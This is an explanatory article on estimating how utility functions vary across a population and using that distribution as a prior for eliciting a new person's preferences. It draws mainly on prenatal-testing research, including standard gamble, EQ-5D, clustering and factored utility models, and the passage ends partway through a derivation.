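# Learning population distributions over utility functions and using them as priors for new individuals

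## What is a distribution over utility functions, and what is it for?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a decision, so that a person prefers the option with the higher expected number. A distribution over utility functions is a probability distribution that describes how these functions differ within a group, including which are common, which are rare, and which values tend to occur together. It is mainly used as a starting belief about someone new. An adviser, such as a doctor or a computer program, helping a stranger choose can start from the spread of values among earlier people and revise that belief as the stranger answers questions.

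Computer scientists at Stanford University developed the idea around 2000 using one medical choice, prenatal testing for Down syndrome. A pregnant woman can have chorionic villus sampling (CVS), which takes tissue from the placenta early in the pregnancy, amniocentesis, which takes fluid from around the fetus some weeks later, or neither. Both tests show whether the fetus has the condition, and both carry some risk of miscarriage. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes each outcome by five attributes: the type of test (3 possible values), the status of the fetus (2), whether the pregnancy ends in miscarriage or termination (3), what the woman knows about the fetus (3), and whether she later has a successful pregnancy (2). Together these make 108 possible outcomes.

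### Expected utility

To compare options, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability under the option and add up:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Under the prevailing theory of rational choice, the option to take is the one with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) surveys rival theories.

A stripped-down version of the prenatal choice shows how much hangs on the utilities. Suppose a woman fears two things only, a miscarriage that the test causes and the birth of a child with Down syndrome that the test would have revealed. Give the birth of an unaffected child the utility 1. Let the test cause a miscarriage with probability m = 0.5% and let the fetus be affected with probability p = 0.4%. Anna puts miscarriage at 0.9 and an affected birth at 0.6. Her expected loss from testing is 0.005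 × 0.1 = 0.0005, and from going without it is 0.004 × 0.4 = 0.0016, so she should have the test. Beth puts miscarriage at 0.5 and an affected birth at 0.8. Her losses are 0.0025 and 0.0008, and she should go without. In general the test is better when

$$p\,(1-u_{\text{affected}}) > m\,(1-u_{\text{miscarriage}}).$$

The numbers represent each woman's view of her own prospects, not the worth of a child. The sketch leaves out what ending an affected pregnancy would mean to her, which the 108-outcome model includes.

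### Where the numbers come from

The standard gamble measures an outcome's utility by the risk a person would accept to avoid it. The interviewer assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then offers a choice between the outcome being measured, for certain, and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability q and the worst with probability 1 − q. In the medical version that Chajewska and colleagues quote, the gamble is a pill that either cures a chronic condition or kills painlessly. Suppose a patient would take the pill at a 95% chance of cure, would refuse it at 85%, and cannot decide at 90%. The two options then have equal expected utility at 90%, so the utility of living with the condition is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90.

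Finding a person's indifference point takes a series of questions for every outcome. Interviewers may lower q in small steps, alternate between high and low values, or halve the interval each time, and the final figure depends partly on which procedure they use. Chajewska and colleagues add that people make most of their errors when q is close to their indifference point, where the method requires precise answers.

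With a visual analogue scale, the person marks a point on a line from the worst outcome to the best, and the interviewer reads its position as the utility. This is quicker than a gamble, but the mark doesn't reflect the person's attitude to risk, so using it in an expected-utility calculation is less justified. The two methods yield very different values. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, had both kinds of answer from the same women and treated them as two separate databases.

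Neither method scales to a whole utility function. In the prenatal interviews that Chajewska and Koller drew on, interviewers elicited utilities for about 10 outcomes an hour. At that speed, 108 outcomes take nearly eleven hours, and the 66 that remain after simplification and the removal of very unlikely outcomes take more than six. Practitioners also told them that people tire and give more inconsistent answers after the first few questions. Experts can't fill in missing utilities as they can missing probabilities, because the next woman's utilities may be different.

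### One function for everybody

The usual solution was to use a single "universal" utility function for all patients. Chajewska and colleagues blame this practice for the old rule that doctors should offer prenatal testing, by CVS or amniocentesis, to women who will be 35 or older on their due date. Newberger (2000) stated the rule for American family doctors in *Down Syndrome*. However, according to *Use of age as a threshold for recommending prenatal diagnosis is questioned*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a consensus panel recommended the cutoff in 1979 partly because screening resources were scarce and partly because testing from that age would save more money than it cost. The cutoff also reflected a utility judgement, because at about 35 the chance that the test causes a miscarriage roughly equals the chance that the fetus is affected. In the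 inequality above, p = m marks the boundary only if the two losses are given equal weight.

Most women do not consider the two outcomes equally bad. AHRQ reports that 83% of the women whose preferences critics of the rule had collected would rather have a procedure-related miscarriage than give birth to a child with Down syndrome. An equal-risk threshold comes too late for these women, and those below the threshold age were not routinely offered testing. But MPR News' *More women skip prenatal tests over risk worries* (2014) describes a study of 710 women around San Francisco in which the well-informed were more likely to decline testing, even when it was free. Raising or lowering the threshold would help one of these groups and harm the other.

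Pregnant women vary widely in the utility they assign to miscarriage. Grobman, Dooley and colleagues (2002), in *Preference assessment of prenatal diagnosis for Down syndrome*, interviewed 186 pregnant women and found a mean utility of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.31, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Kuppermann, Goldberg and colleagues (1999), in *Who should be offered prenatal diagnosis?*, concluded that guidelines should consider each patient's preferences as well as her risk, and professional bodies have since moved in that direction. Guideline Central's *Screening for Fetal Chromosomal Abnormalities* (2020) reproduces the American recommendation to offer screening and diagnostic testing to all pregnant women regardless of age, with each free to decline.

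Estimates of the medical risk have also changed. *Risk of miscarriage following amniocentesis or chorionic villus sampling* (Salomon, Sotiriadis and colleagues, 2019) pooled the controlled studies and put the added risk of miscarriage from amniocentesis at 0.30%, or at 0.12% (with an interval that includes zero) where the comparison group had a similar risk of chromosomal abnormality. At 0.12%, Beth's expected loss from testing falls from 0.0025 to 0.0006, below her 0.0008 for not testing, so the advice reverses and favors testing. A doctor can look up the risk, but Beth's 0.5 for miscarriage has to come from Beth or from a good guess about women like her.

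### Utilities as random variables

Chajewska and Koller proposed a systematic way to make that guess. Decision theorists had long assigned probabilities to events but taken utilities as given. Chajewska and Koller instead treated the utility a person assigns to an outcome as a random variable, and learned its density from a database of earlier people's utility functions, some of which were incomplete. Such databases existed because medical centres were already collecting utilities for cost-benefit analyses of new treatments. Chajewska and colleagues then used the population distribution as a prior for each new patient.

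The distribution is a joint density over the utilities of all the outcomes, $p(u(o_1), \ldots, u(o_n))$, so it can capture correlations between them. For example, a woman's utility for one outcome that involves a child with Down syndrome probably correlates with her utility for another such outcome. One answer therefore gives information about many outcomes she has not been asked about, so an adviser can hope to need far fewer than 108 answers.

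Before the first answer, though, the distribution changes less than one might expect. Expected utility is linear in the utilities, so averaging over all the functions a person might have gives the same result as using the average function:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o)\Big] = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}[u(o)].$$

An adviser who knows only the population distribution gives the same advice as a doctor who applies the population's mean utility function to every patient. The spread around the mean indicates how much worse off that advice could leave a patient who is far from average, and it determines how much the adviser's belief should change when the patient answers questions about her preferences.

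### Three things called uncertainty

"Uncertainty about utilities" can mean three different things. The first is variation between people, or heterogeneity. Anna and Beth value a miscarriage differently, and they would still differ even if an adviser knew both women perfectly. The second is ignorance about one person. Beth has a utility for miscarriage that the adviser does not know, and the adviser can reduce this ignorance by asking her questions, which does not change the variation between women. The third is noise in the answers. Beth may answer 0.45 one afternoon and 0.55 on another without having changed her mind.

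Stated utilities vary both because people differ and because they answer imprecisely. Grobman and colleagues' standard deviation of 0.31 among women includes both sources of variation. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variances add. With an error standard deviation of, say, 0.15, the true standard deviation between women would be √(0.31² − 0.15²), or about 0.27. Ignoring the noise therefore makes the estimated population distribution too wide. Chajewska and Koller separate the two sources by modelling each stated utility as a true value plus a random error.

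Using the variation among people already studied to represent uncertainty about a new person requires an assumption that statisticians call exchangeability. The new person is exchangeable with the others if relabelling everybody, including her, would leave the joint probability of their utilities unchanged. Before she has given any answers, she is then like a random draw from the group. (Chajewska and Koller assume slightly more, that all individuals are independent draws from one distribution.) Under this assumption, an adviser can use the spread of utilities among past patients to represent uncertainty about the next patient's utilities. The population distribution used in this way is called the population prior, and combining it with her answers gives the posterior.

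Exchangeability depends on what the adviser knows. Practitioners told Chajewska and colleagues that a woman who knows a child with Down syndrome is more likely to rate such a birth as less desirable. Once the adviser learns that a patient knows such a child, the patient resembles a draw from the women who share that experience rather than from all women. Experience may have the opposite effect for other outcomes. Chajewska and Koller mention a finding that people who have lived through an outcome tend to assign it a higher utility than people who only imagine it.

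### No natural zero or unit

A person's choices don't determine the zero or unit of their utility function. Replacing a utility function u with v = αu + β, for any positive α and any β, leaves the ranking of options by expected utility unchanged, so no choice the person makes could distinguish u from v. Temperature similarly has no single correct zero or degree. To put two people's utility functions into one distribution, we therefore have to choose a zero and a unit for each of them, which is called normalisation.

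The choice of scale affects what the distribution looks like. For example, the utilities of two more invented women, Carla and Dina, can be written on two scales. Scale 1 sets a healthy birth at 1 and a miscarriage that rules out later pregnancy at 0. Scale 2 also sets a healthy birth at 1, but its 0 is a miscarriage after which another pregnancy is possible.

| Outcome | Carla, scale 1 | Dina, scale 1 | Carla, scale 2 | Dina, scale 2 |
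|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy birth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Birth of a child with Down syndrome | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Miscarriage, later pregnancy possible | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscarriage, no later pregnancy | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −4 |

On scale 1, the women disagree about the two middle outcomes and agree about the last. On scale 2, they disagree only about the last. Both scales correctly describe the same preferences for each woman, so a statement such as "women vary a good deal in how they value a miscarriage" is incomplete without the scale's anchors.

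The choice of scale can also change which decision is recommended. Suppose a pregnancy will end in a miscarriage without treatment, with later pregnancy still possible. A treatment offers a 72% chance of a healthy birth and a 28% chance of a miscarriage with no later pregnancy. Carla would accept it because she requires at least a 60% chance of a healthy birth, while Dina would refuse because she requires 80%. The adviser thinks the patient is equally likely to be like either. On scale 1, treatment has an expected utility of 0.72 and going without has an average utility of 0.70, so the adviser recommends treatment. On scale 2, a miscarriage with no later pregnancy has an average utility of −2.75, so treatment has an expected utility of 0.72 − 0.28 × 2.75 = −0.05. Going without has a utility of 0, so the adviser recommends against treatment. The recommendations differ because scale 2 stretches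 Dina's utilities twice as much as Carla's, which makes her reluctance count double in the average.

Boutilier (2003) raised this problem in general form, noting that decisions based on an average over utility functions are sensitive to how each function is scaled. He used the axioms of decision theory to find the conditions under which such averages make sense. In practice, researchers choose a scale by convention. Chajewska and colleagues give everyone the same best and worst outcomes, with utilities of 1 and 0. This convention is easiest to defend when people agree on which outcomes are best and worst. Even then, researchers are deciding to count each person's full range equally, because they can't learn from choices between gambles whether a healthy birth means as much to Carla as to Dina.

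When utility is a weighted sum of attributes, only the unit of measurement is arbitrary. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) fixes it in two ways, by making the weights add up to 1 or by giving the weight vector length 1. The two conventions are equivalent for one person but can give different results for a group. If one person cares only about the first of two attributes and another cares about both equally, their average weight on the first attribute is 3 times that on the second when weights add up to 1, and about 2.4 times when weight vectors have length 1.

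### The method in three steps

After fixing a normalisation, the analyst starts with records of earlier people's utilities, such as the interviews with 51 women considering prenatal diagnosis that both Stanford papers used. The analyst estimates the population distribution from these records. Chajewska and Koller did this by fitting a mixture model, with one component for each group of women with similar utilities. The adviser then uses the distribution as the prior for a new patient and updates it after each answer she gives.

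## What records reveal people's utilities?

To estimate how utility functions vary within a group, an analyst needs records that show how each person valued several outcomes. Such records are scarce because most researchers who measure utilities want to know whether a treatment is worth its cost, and they need only averages for that. Other records contain only people's choices, from which the analyst has to infer the values.

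| Kind of record | What it contains | What is missing | Do individual differences survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities elicited in interviews | A number for each outcome the interviewer asked about | All other outcomes | Yes, in the original file |
| Registries of published values | Mostly one average per health state | The individual answers | No |
| Stated-choice surveys | The option each person picks from invented sets | How strongly the person prefers it | Partly, if each person chooses several times |
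| Stakeholder rankings | An order of preference | The distances between ranks | Yes in the raw rankings, less so after pooling |
| Purchases, trips and other real decisions | What the person did | What the person believed and what else was on offer | Partly, if the record links one person's decisions |

### The prenatal interviews

The interviews behind both Stanford papers come from a study with a different aim. In *Can Preference Scores for Discrete States Be Used to Derive Preference Scores*, Kuppermann, Shiboski and colleagues (1997) tested whether a woman's utility for a sequence of events can be derived from her utilities for the separate events. One such sequence is an early test, an accurate result, a miscarriage caused by the test and no later pregnancy. The method worked poorly for individual women but well for averages, where regression models explained 82% or 85% of the variation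 in the mean visual analogue scores, depending on how the scale was anchored. The researchers therefore advised asking each patient about the sequences themselves, and using the derived utilities only for population means.

The published study reports 121 pregnant women, but the database Stanford received held records for 70. Chajewska and Koller write that these women came from a counselling session at the Prenatal Diagnosis Center of the University of California, San Francisco. They had not yet decided which test to have or, in some cases, whether to have one. Of the 70, 51 completed the whole interview, which used both the standard gamble and a visual analogue scale to assess 22 outcomes. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (2013) used the same 70 records in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, a 1998 conference paper later posted online, and counted 55 with no missing values.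 Neither paper explains why the counts differ.

For each method, the file holds 51 × 22 = 1,122 numbers, one for each woman and outcome, so an analyst can see whether the women who rate a miscarriage low also rate the birth of an affected child low. But 86 of the 108 possible outcomes are absent, and the file can't directly show how a woman's utility for one of those relates to the utilities she stated. Chajewska and Koller treated the absent values as missing data and filled them in using assumptions about the structure of the utility function. Even the 22 recorded outcomes form 231 pairs, each with its own correlation, and 51 women are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. If the correlation in a sample of that size is 0.3, the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.53, which is a weak basis for deciding how much an answer about one outcome should change the adviser's belief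 about another.

The scale ran from the death of the pregnant woman, at zero, to a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy in which she knew throughout that the baby was unaffected. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues explain that analysts commonly add death to the list because they presume it is equally bad for everyone, while the worst of the other outcomes may not be. The interviewers in the breast-reconstruction study *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* did not presume this. After patients had rated nine outcomes from 0 to 100, the interviewer added a card marked "death" and told them they could place it above any outcome they thought was worse.

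Some interview records are harder to compare across people than the prenatal file. *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto, 2013) uses data from an earlier experiment in which 44 students at the University of Michigan each answered 42 questions about length of life. A typical question offered an even chance of living m or n more years in good health and asked how many certain years, p, would be just as good. Each answer gives one equation, u(m) + u(n) = 2u(p). Suppose one student considers 8 certain years as good as an even chance of 0 or 20, and another says 6. With u(0) = 0 and u(20) = 1, the first student's answer gives u(8) = 0.5 and the second's gives u(6) = 0.5. These are utilities for different outcomes, so the analyst can't pool them and take a standard deviation.

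### Why one study made two databases

*Cost effectiveness of outpatient treatment for febrile neutropaenia in adult cancer patients* gives an idea of how far standard gamble and visual analogue values can differ. In that study 77 cancer patients in Toronto marked visual analogue scales, and the researchers converted each mark v into a standard gamble utility with a formula from earlier work:

$$u = 1-(1-v)^{1.61}$$

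The formula converts a mark of 0.50 to a utility of 0.67. It also compresses the top of the scale, converting marks of 0.80 and 0.95 to 0.93 and 0.99. The same population can therefore appear varied or nearly unanimous, depending on the method used.

*Evaluation of Preference and Utility Measures for Transoral Thyroidectomy*, which compared thyroid operations through the mouth and through the neck, also found lower visual analogue scores than standard gamble scores, in every scenario. The researchers suggest that respondents dislike risk and overestimate small probabilities, which makes them reluctant to gamble and so raises the utility they appear to assign to the certain outcome. They also found differences by gender and ethnicity in the standard gamble scores but none in the visual analogue scores. The choice of method can therefore affect whether two groups seem to have different utilities.

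Chajewska and Koller say they kept the prenatal answers in two databases because the two methods disagreed so much. Pooling the answers would make a difference between methods look like a difference between people. Suppose all women had identical preferences, and each rated an outcome 0.50 on the line and 0.67 by standard gamble. The pooled answers would have a standard deviation of 0.085, even though the women did not differ. A mixture model might even identify two types of women when the answers differed only by method.

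Converting the marks first doesn't solve this. Two patients who both mark 0.50 get the same 0.67, even if one would accept a dangerous operation and the other would refuse it. The formula describes the typical relation between the methods, but a prior for a new patient must also account for how individual patients depart from it.

### Health catalogues and the EQ-5D

A larger sample is not necessarily more informative. *The Beaver Dam Health Outcomes Study* (Fryback, Dasbach and colleagues, 1993) reported on 1,356 interviews with a random sample of adults aged 45 to 89 in a Wisconsin town. The interview included a time trade-off, which measures the utility of a health state by how much life a person would give up to escape it. If someone considers ten years in that state as good as eight in perfect health, its utility for them is 0.8.

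Each participant rated only their own current health. If a man with arthritis answers 0.8 and a woman with diabetes answers 0.9, the difference may lie in their illnesses or in their values. One number per person can't separate the two or show which utilities are correlated. The catalogue gives mean scores by sex, age and medical condition. In *A Proposed Method for Monitoring U.S. Population Health*, Stewart, Woodward and Cutler (2005) went back to the individual data, by then on 1,420 adults, and regressed the ratings on each person's symptoms and impairments to estimate how much each lowers the rating on average. Differences in values remain in the residuals, mixed with the effects of unrecorded illness and careless answers.

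The surveys behind the EQ-5D, a short health questionnaire, come closer to what is needed. The original version asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, with three levels for each, giving 3⁵ = 243 health states. Survey teams ask members of the public to value some of these states, usually by time trade-off, so the interview file can contain several utilities from the same person. Most people use the published value set, which reduces the survey to one number per state. AHRQ's *U.S. Valuation of the EuroQol EQ-5D Health States* describes how time trade-off exercises and statistical imputation produced such a set for the United States.

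*Mapping CushingQOL scores to EQ-5D utility values* quotes the British formula for EQ-5D utilities. The formula starts from 1 and subtracts 0.081 for having any problem, a further 0.269 if any problem is at the worst level, and then an amount for each particular problem, such as 0.069 for some difficulty in walking or 0.314 for being confined to bed. Someone whose only problem is some difficulty in walking gets 0.85, and someone whose only problem is being confined to bed gets 0.336. Everyone in the same state gets the same number, including people who would mind it much more or much less than others.

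A published distribution of EQ-5D scores may not show how people's preferences vary. *Comparing the EQ-5D 3L and 5L* reports a mean score of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.15 in a general population. All the scores come from one value set, so two people who gave the same answers to the questionnaire have the same score, even if their preferences differ. The standard deviation therefore measures only how much their health differs.

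### Registries of averages

In their 1998 paper, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues hoped that databases of patients' utility functions would soon exist for many medical decisions. The Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Registry at Tufts Medical Center in Boston started the same year, but it mostly collects cost-effectiveness analyses rather than patients' utility functions. According to Tufts-CEVR (2025), the centre that runs it, the registry covers over 14,000 analyses with more than 50 variables each. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis (CEA) Registry Updated Through 2016* reported 26,150 utility weights when the registry covered less than half as many analyses.

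Tufts-CEVR lets the public search a selection of the data and lets paying sponsors download all of it. Its *CEA Registry* page directs academic, government and non-profit researchers to the registry team. Since May 2025, premium access has been free to members of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, who are students or who do academic or government research in low- and middle-income countries.

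Tufts-CEVR's *The Cost-Effectiveness Analysis (CEA) Registry User Manual* (2022) requires trained readers to enter a health state, its utility, the method of measurement and the source. They add a range, standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval if the article used one in its sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see whether the conclusion holds. The problem is that these records omit the individual answers, which stay with whoever did the interviews.

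A mean utility reveals very little about how much people differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mean of μ allows any standard deviation from 0 to √(μ(1 − μ)). For example, Grobman and colleagues' mean utility for miscarriage was 0.76. The standard deviation would be 0 if every woman put it at exactly 0.76, and 0.43 if 76% of women put it at 1 and 24% at 0. Advice based on the average would suit every woman in the first population, but no woman in the second holds the average value.

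A recorded measure of uncertainty often describes how precisely the mean was estimated rather than how much people's utilities vary. In Grobman and colleagues' sample of 186 women, for example, the standard deviation was 0.31, so the standard error of the mean was 0.31/√186, or about 0.023. That gives a 95% interval for the mean from about 0.72 to 0.80. An analyst who took that interval for the range of women's utilities would build a prior nearly 14 times too narrow. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the sample size recovers the standard deviation, but the registry's form for utility weights has no field for the number of people interviewed, so the analyst has to look it up in the original article.

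Even a full set of means and standard deviations would leave out the correlations. Suppose two outcomes have mean utilities of 0.7 and 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the difference between them is roughly normal. About 23% of people prefer the outcome with the lower mean if the correlation is 0.9, and about 41% do if it is zero. Both cases give the same table of means and standard deviations, so an analyst can't distinguish them by averaging more data.

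### Choices and rankings

Researchers can also run a stated-choice survey, which describes invented options by their attributes and has each respondent pick one, usually several times, instead of asking for numbers. Suppose a traveller would rather pay $8 for a 30-minute journey than $5 for a 45-minute one. She is willing to pay $3 to save 15 minutes, so she values her time at $12 an hour or more. If she then refuses to pay another $4 to save 10 more minutes, she values it at no more than $24 an hour. Provided that she answered without error, her two choices place her value of time between $12 and $24 an hour, whereas a single choice would have given only one of these bounds.

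A survey of hypothetical choices can reveal individual differences if the data link each respondent's choices. The analyst still has to separate taste from noise, since people sometimes pick the option they like less. The main advantage of these surveys is that the designer controls the options and can offer slow, expensive journeys and fast, cheap ones that no railway sells. This makes it possible to learn separately how price and speed affect choices. The drawback is that respondents don't have to pay for the tickets they choose.

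Rankings yield more comparisons per question. In *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, Neslo and Cooke (2011) started from an extended EQ-5D with six attributes and 729 possible states. They chose 17 states, none of which was worse than another on every attribute, and asked 19 people to rank them in five groups of five. The last two states of each group were also the first two of the next. Each group yields 10 pairwise comparisons, so each participant made 50, of which 4 were repeats. Asking about every pair of the 729 states would have taken more than 265,000 questions.

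The repeated pairs tested consistency, and 13 of the 19 people ordered all four the same way both times. This test is lenient, because someone ranking at random would pass it one time in sixteen. The participants agreed with one another only moderately. The five groups scored between 0.32 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Neslo and Cooke conclude that looking for a single utility function for a group is "a fool's errand" and that the analyst should look for a distribution.

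For the estimation, however, they pooled the rankings into frequencies, such as the share of participants who put a given state second in its group. Pooling loses the link between one person's answers in different groups. If half the participants put pain last in one group of states and half put immobility last in another, the frequencies don't show whether these were the same people. The analyst then has to model this link, even though the raw rankings contained it.

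### Real decisions

Unlike interview answers, purchases, journeys and medical decisions have consequences that the person must live with. They are also plentiful. A shop's loyalty-card file may record hundreds of purchases by one customer, which can reveal a good deal about that person's tastes. A hospital chart may contain only one decision about a test, showing just which side of a threshold the patient's utilities fall on.

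What a choice implies about a person's utilities depends on facts that the record often omits. Suppose a woman declines amniocentesis, and a simple model assumes that she weighs only a miscarriage against an affected birth. If the test carries a 0.5% risk of miscarriage and the fetus has a 0.4% chance of being affected, her refusal implies that the loss from an affected birth is less than 1.25 times the loss from a miscarriage. If she believed that the test added a risk of only 0.12%, the same refusal implies that it is less than 0.3 times. She may also have refused because of the price, or because nobody told her about the alternative. Her chart records the refusal, but seldom the risk she had in mind.

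## How is the distribution estimated from stated utilities?

When the records contain stated utilities, as the prenatal file does, an adviser can use them without a probability model by finding earlier people who resemble the new person. Two research groups presented methods of this kind at the same conference in 1998. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues sorted the women on file into a few groups and assigned each new woman to one of them. In *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, which also went online only years later, Ha and Haddawy (2013) looked for the single most similar person. In 2000, Chajewska and Koller again used groups but also estimated how much the people within a group differ and how imprecisely they answer.

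### Prototypes

Grouping utility functions requires a measure of how far apart they are. Euclidean distance counts every outcome equally, including outcomes so unlikely that they hardly affect any decision. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues measured the cost of bad advice instead. If a woman with utility function u follows the strategy that is best for another function v, her utility loss is

$$UL(u,v) = EU_u(s^*_u) - EU_u(s^*_v),$$

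where $s^*_u$ and $s^*_v$ are the best strategies for u and v, both valued with her own utilities.

Anna and Beth, the invented women, had different best choices. Anna should have the test, and she would lose 0.0016 − 0.0005 = 0.0011 by following Beth's strategy of going without. Beth would lose 0.0025 − 0.0008 = 0.0017 by following Anna's. The distance between them is the average of the two losses, 0.0014. Suppose a third woman, Emma, puts miscarriage at 0.99 and an affected birth at 0.9. Her utilities are very different from Anna's, but she should also have the test, so her distance from Anna is zero.

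The program starts with every woman in a group of her own. It then repeatedly merges the two closest groups, measured by the average distance between their members, until it reaches the number of groups the analyst wants. It picks as each group's prototype the member whose best strategy would make the others lose the least utility in total. A woman's best strategy depends on her risks as well as her utilities, so the researchers grouped the same women separately for each of four ages, from the teens to 45.

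The method is meant to avoid eliciting all of a new woman's utilities, so the adviser cannot assign her to a group by comparing them all with the utilities on file. The researchers instead built a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. In some, the woman chooses between two outcomes, and in others between an outcome and a gamble with fixed odds. At each branch, the program picks the question whose answer best separates the groups. For gambles, it looks for odds that fall in a gap between the utilities on file, because people answer unreliably when they value the two options about equally.

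Only 4 of the model's 18 strategies were best under any of the 55 complete utility functions. The same four appeared at every age, although the number of women each one suited changed. With the trees, a teenage mother had to give at most six answers and a 45-year-old at most five, whereas a full interview requires 22 utilities.

The error on held-out women was lower with more than four groups, even though there were only four strategies. Women who should follow the same strategy can have very different utilities, and a small, compact group is easier to identify from a few answers than a scattered one. With too many groups the error rose again, because the tree began to fit the peculiarities of particular women.

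The main weakness of the method is that the adviser treats the new woman as if she were her prototype, with no indication of how much she may differ from it.

### The most similar person on file

Ha and Haddawy define the distance between two people as the probability that they rank a randomly chosen pair of options differently. If one person ranks three films A, B, C and another ranks them C, A, B, they disagree on two of the three pairs, so the distance is 2/3. The measure depends only on preferences, so the arbitrary choice of zero and unit for a utility function doesn't affect it. The distance also works for gambles. Two people with utilities (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 3) for the same three outcomes rank the outcomes identically, but they disagree about one in nine randomly drawn pairs of gambles.

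For a new person who has answered only a few questions, the program averages the distance over all the complete rankings that fit the answers. There are far too many to list, so it uses a random sample. The right question can rule out most of these rankings. If half of 50 films are action films and half are dramas, learning that someone prefers every action film to every drama settles 25 × 25 = 625 of the 1,225 pairs.

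Ha and Haddawy tried the method on ten graduate students who had ranked 50 films. They treated one student as new, revealed her preferences gradually, and found that the set of closest matches shrank as expected. But her own ranking was still among the ten, so the test showed only that the program could identify someone whose ranking it already had.

Nguyen and Haddawy (2013), in *The Decision-Theoretic Interactive Video Advisor*, ran a fairer test with data from 500 users of a film-rating service, removing ten of them from the data and treating them as new. At the best settings, these ten users had liked 86% of the films the program recommended, and the recommendations included 40% of the films they had liked. GroupLens, an earlier method that weights other users by how well their ratings correlate with the new user's, scored 65% and 35%. Nguyen and Haddawy attribute the difference to the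 correlation, which can make two users look alike when they have rated very few of the same films. Ten test users are too few to estimate the size of the advantage reliably.

Ha and Haddawy objected to prototypes because none is likely to match a new person exactly, so which one is left after the questions can depend on their order. The nearest case doesn't depend on the order, but Ha, Le and Haddawy pointed out in *Case-Based Preference Elicitation* that even the closest match will typically contradict some of the new person's own answers. They left open how to reconcile the match with those answers.

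One person's answers can also contradict one another. Ha and colleagues later extended the distance to partly known utility functions and applied it to the students' answers about length of life. Only 3 of the 38 students with usable interviews gave answers that a single utility function could fit, even though the researchers had averaged four repetitions of each question. For the other 35, they added answers in random order for as long as some utility function fitted them all, so which answers they used depended on chance. Chajewska and Koller avoid this by assuming that every answer contains some error.

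### Factored utility functions

A utility function for the prenatal decision has 108 values. Chajewska and Koller reduce the number by assuming that the function is a sum of parts, each depending on only a few attributes of the outcome. Such a function is factored. Which attributes have to share a part depends on how they interact. Suppose a woman has these utilities:

| | Later pregnancy | No later pregnancy |
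|---|---|---|
| No miscarriage | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Miscarriage | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A later pregnancy adds 0.1 to her utility if she has not miscarried and 0.5 if she has. It would add the same amount in both cases if miscarriage and later pregnancy had separate parts, so the two attributes need a common part. If having amniocentesis lowered all four values by 0.02, the type of test could have its own part.

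Chajewska and Koller write the function as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. Let m be +1 without a miscarriage and −1 with one, and let f be +1 with a later pregnancy and −1 without. The table then becomes

$$u = 0.7 + 0.25\,m + 0.15\,f - 0.1\,mf.$$

The four weights contain the same information as the four utilities, but they separate the general effect of each attribute from the interaction between the two attributes. If the attributes did not interact, the last weight would be zero and three weights would be enough.

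The saving is larger when there are more attributes. The fetus's status (2 values), the loss of the pregnancy (3) and a later pregnancy (2) make 12 outcomes. Suppose the utility is

$$u = u_1(\text{status}, \text{loss}) + u_2(\text{loss}, \text{later pregnancy}).$$

Each part is a table of 6 numbers. For each of the three values of loss, we can add any amount to $u_1$ and subtract it from $u_2$ without changing the sum, so 3 of the 12 numbers are redundant and 9 weights remain. If all three attributes had separate parts, 5 weights would be enough. A function for the whole prenatal decision with a separate part for each of the five attributes has 9 weights instead of 108.

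It's hard to learn the right factorisation by asking people. They can't say what "miscarriage" alone is worth without assuming something about the other attributes, and some factorisations, such as one with a separate term for each pair of three attributes, have no simple meaning. Earlier researchers used linear regression to look for purely additive functions and rarely found them. Chajewska and Koller therefore try to learn the factorisation from the database and allow it to differ between groups of people.

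### From types to answers

The model describes how a woman's answers might come about. She belongs to one of a few types, which nobody observes. Each type t has its own factorisation, and the weights w of its members follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution:

$$w \sim N(\mu_t, \Sigma_t).$$

Here $\mu_t$ contains the average weights for the type. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$ describes how much each weight varies among its members and which weights tend to vary together. The woman's stated utilities are

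$$u = A_t w + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma_t^2 I).$$

Each row of the matrix $A_t$ lists the values of the patterns for one outcome. In the small table above, the row for a miscarriage followed by a later pregnancy is (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying it by the weights gives 0.7 − 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.7, the utility of that outcome. The last term, ε, is the error in her answers.

Outcomes that share a weight have correlated utilities. If a woman's weight for miscarriage is unusually large, the model predicts low utilities for miscarriage outcomes, including those the interviewer never asked about. The model can therefore use 22 answers to estimate the utilities of the other 86 outcomes.

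The error term is less realistic, because Chajewska and Koller assume that errors are independent from one answer to the next. A woman who dislikes gambling in any form may overstate every utility in a standard gamble, and the model's estimate of her preferences would then include some of this consistent error.

### Estimating one woman's weights

Suppose for a moment that the analyst already knows a type's average weights, covariances and error variance. The most probable weights for a woman of that type are those that minimise

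$$E(w) = \frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\lVert A_t w - u \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2}(w-\mu_t)^T \Sigma_t^{-1} (w-\mu_t).$$

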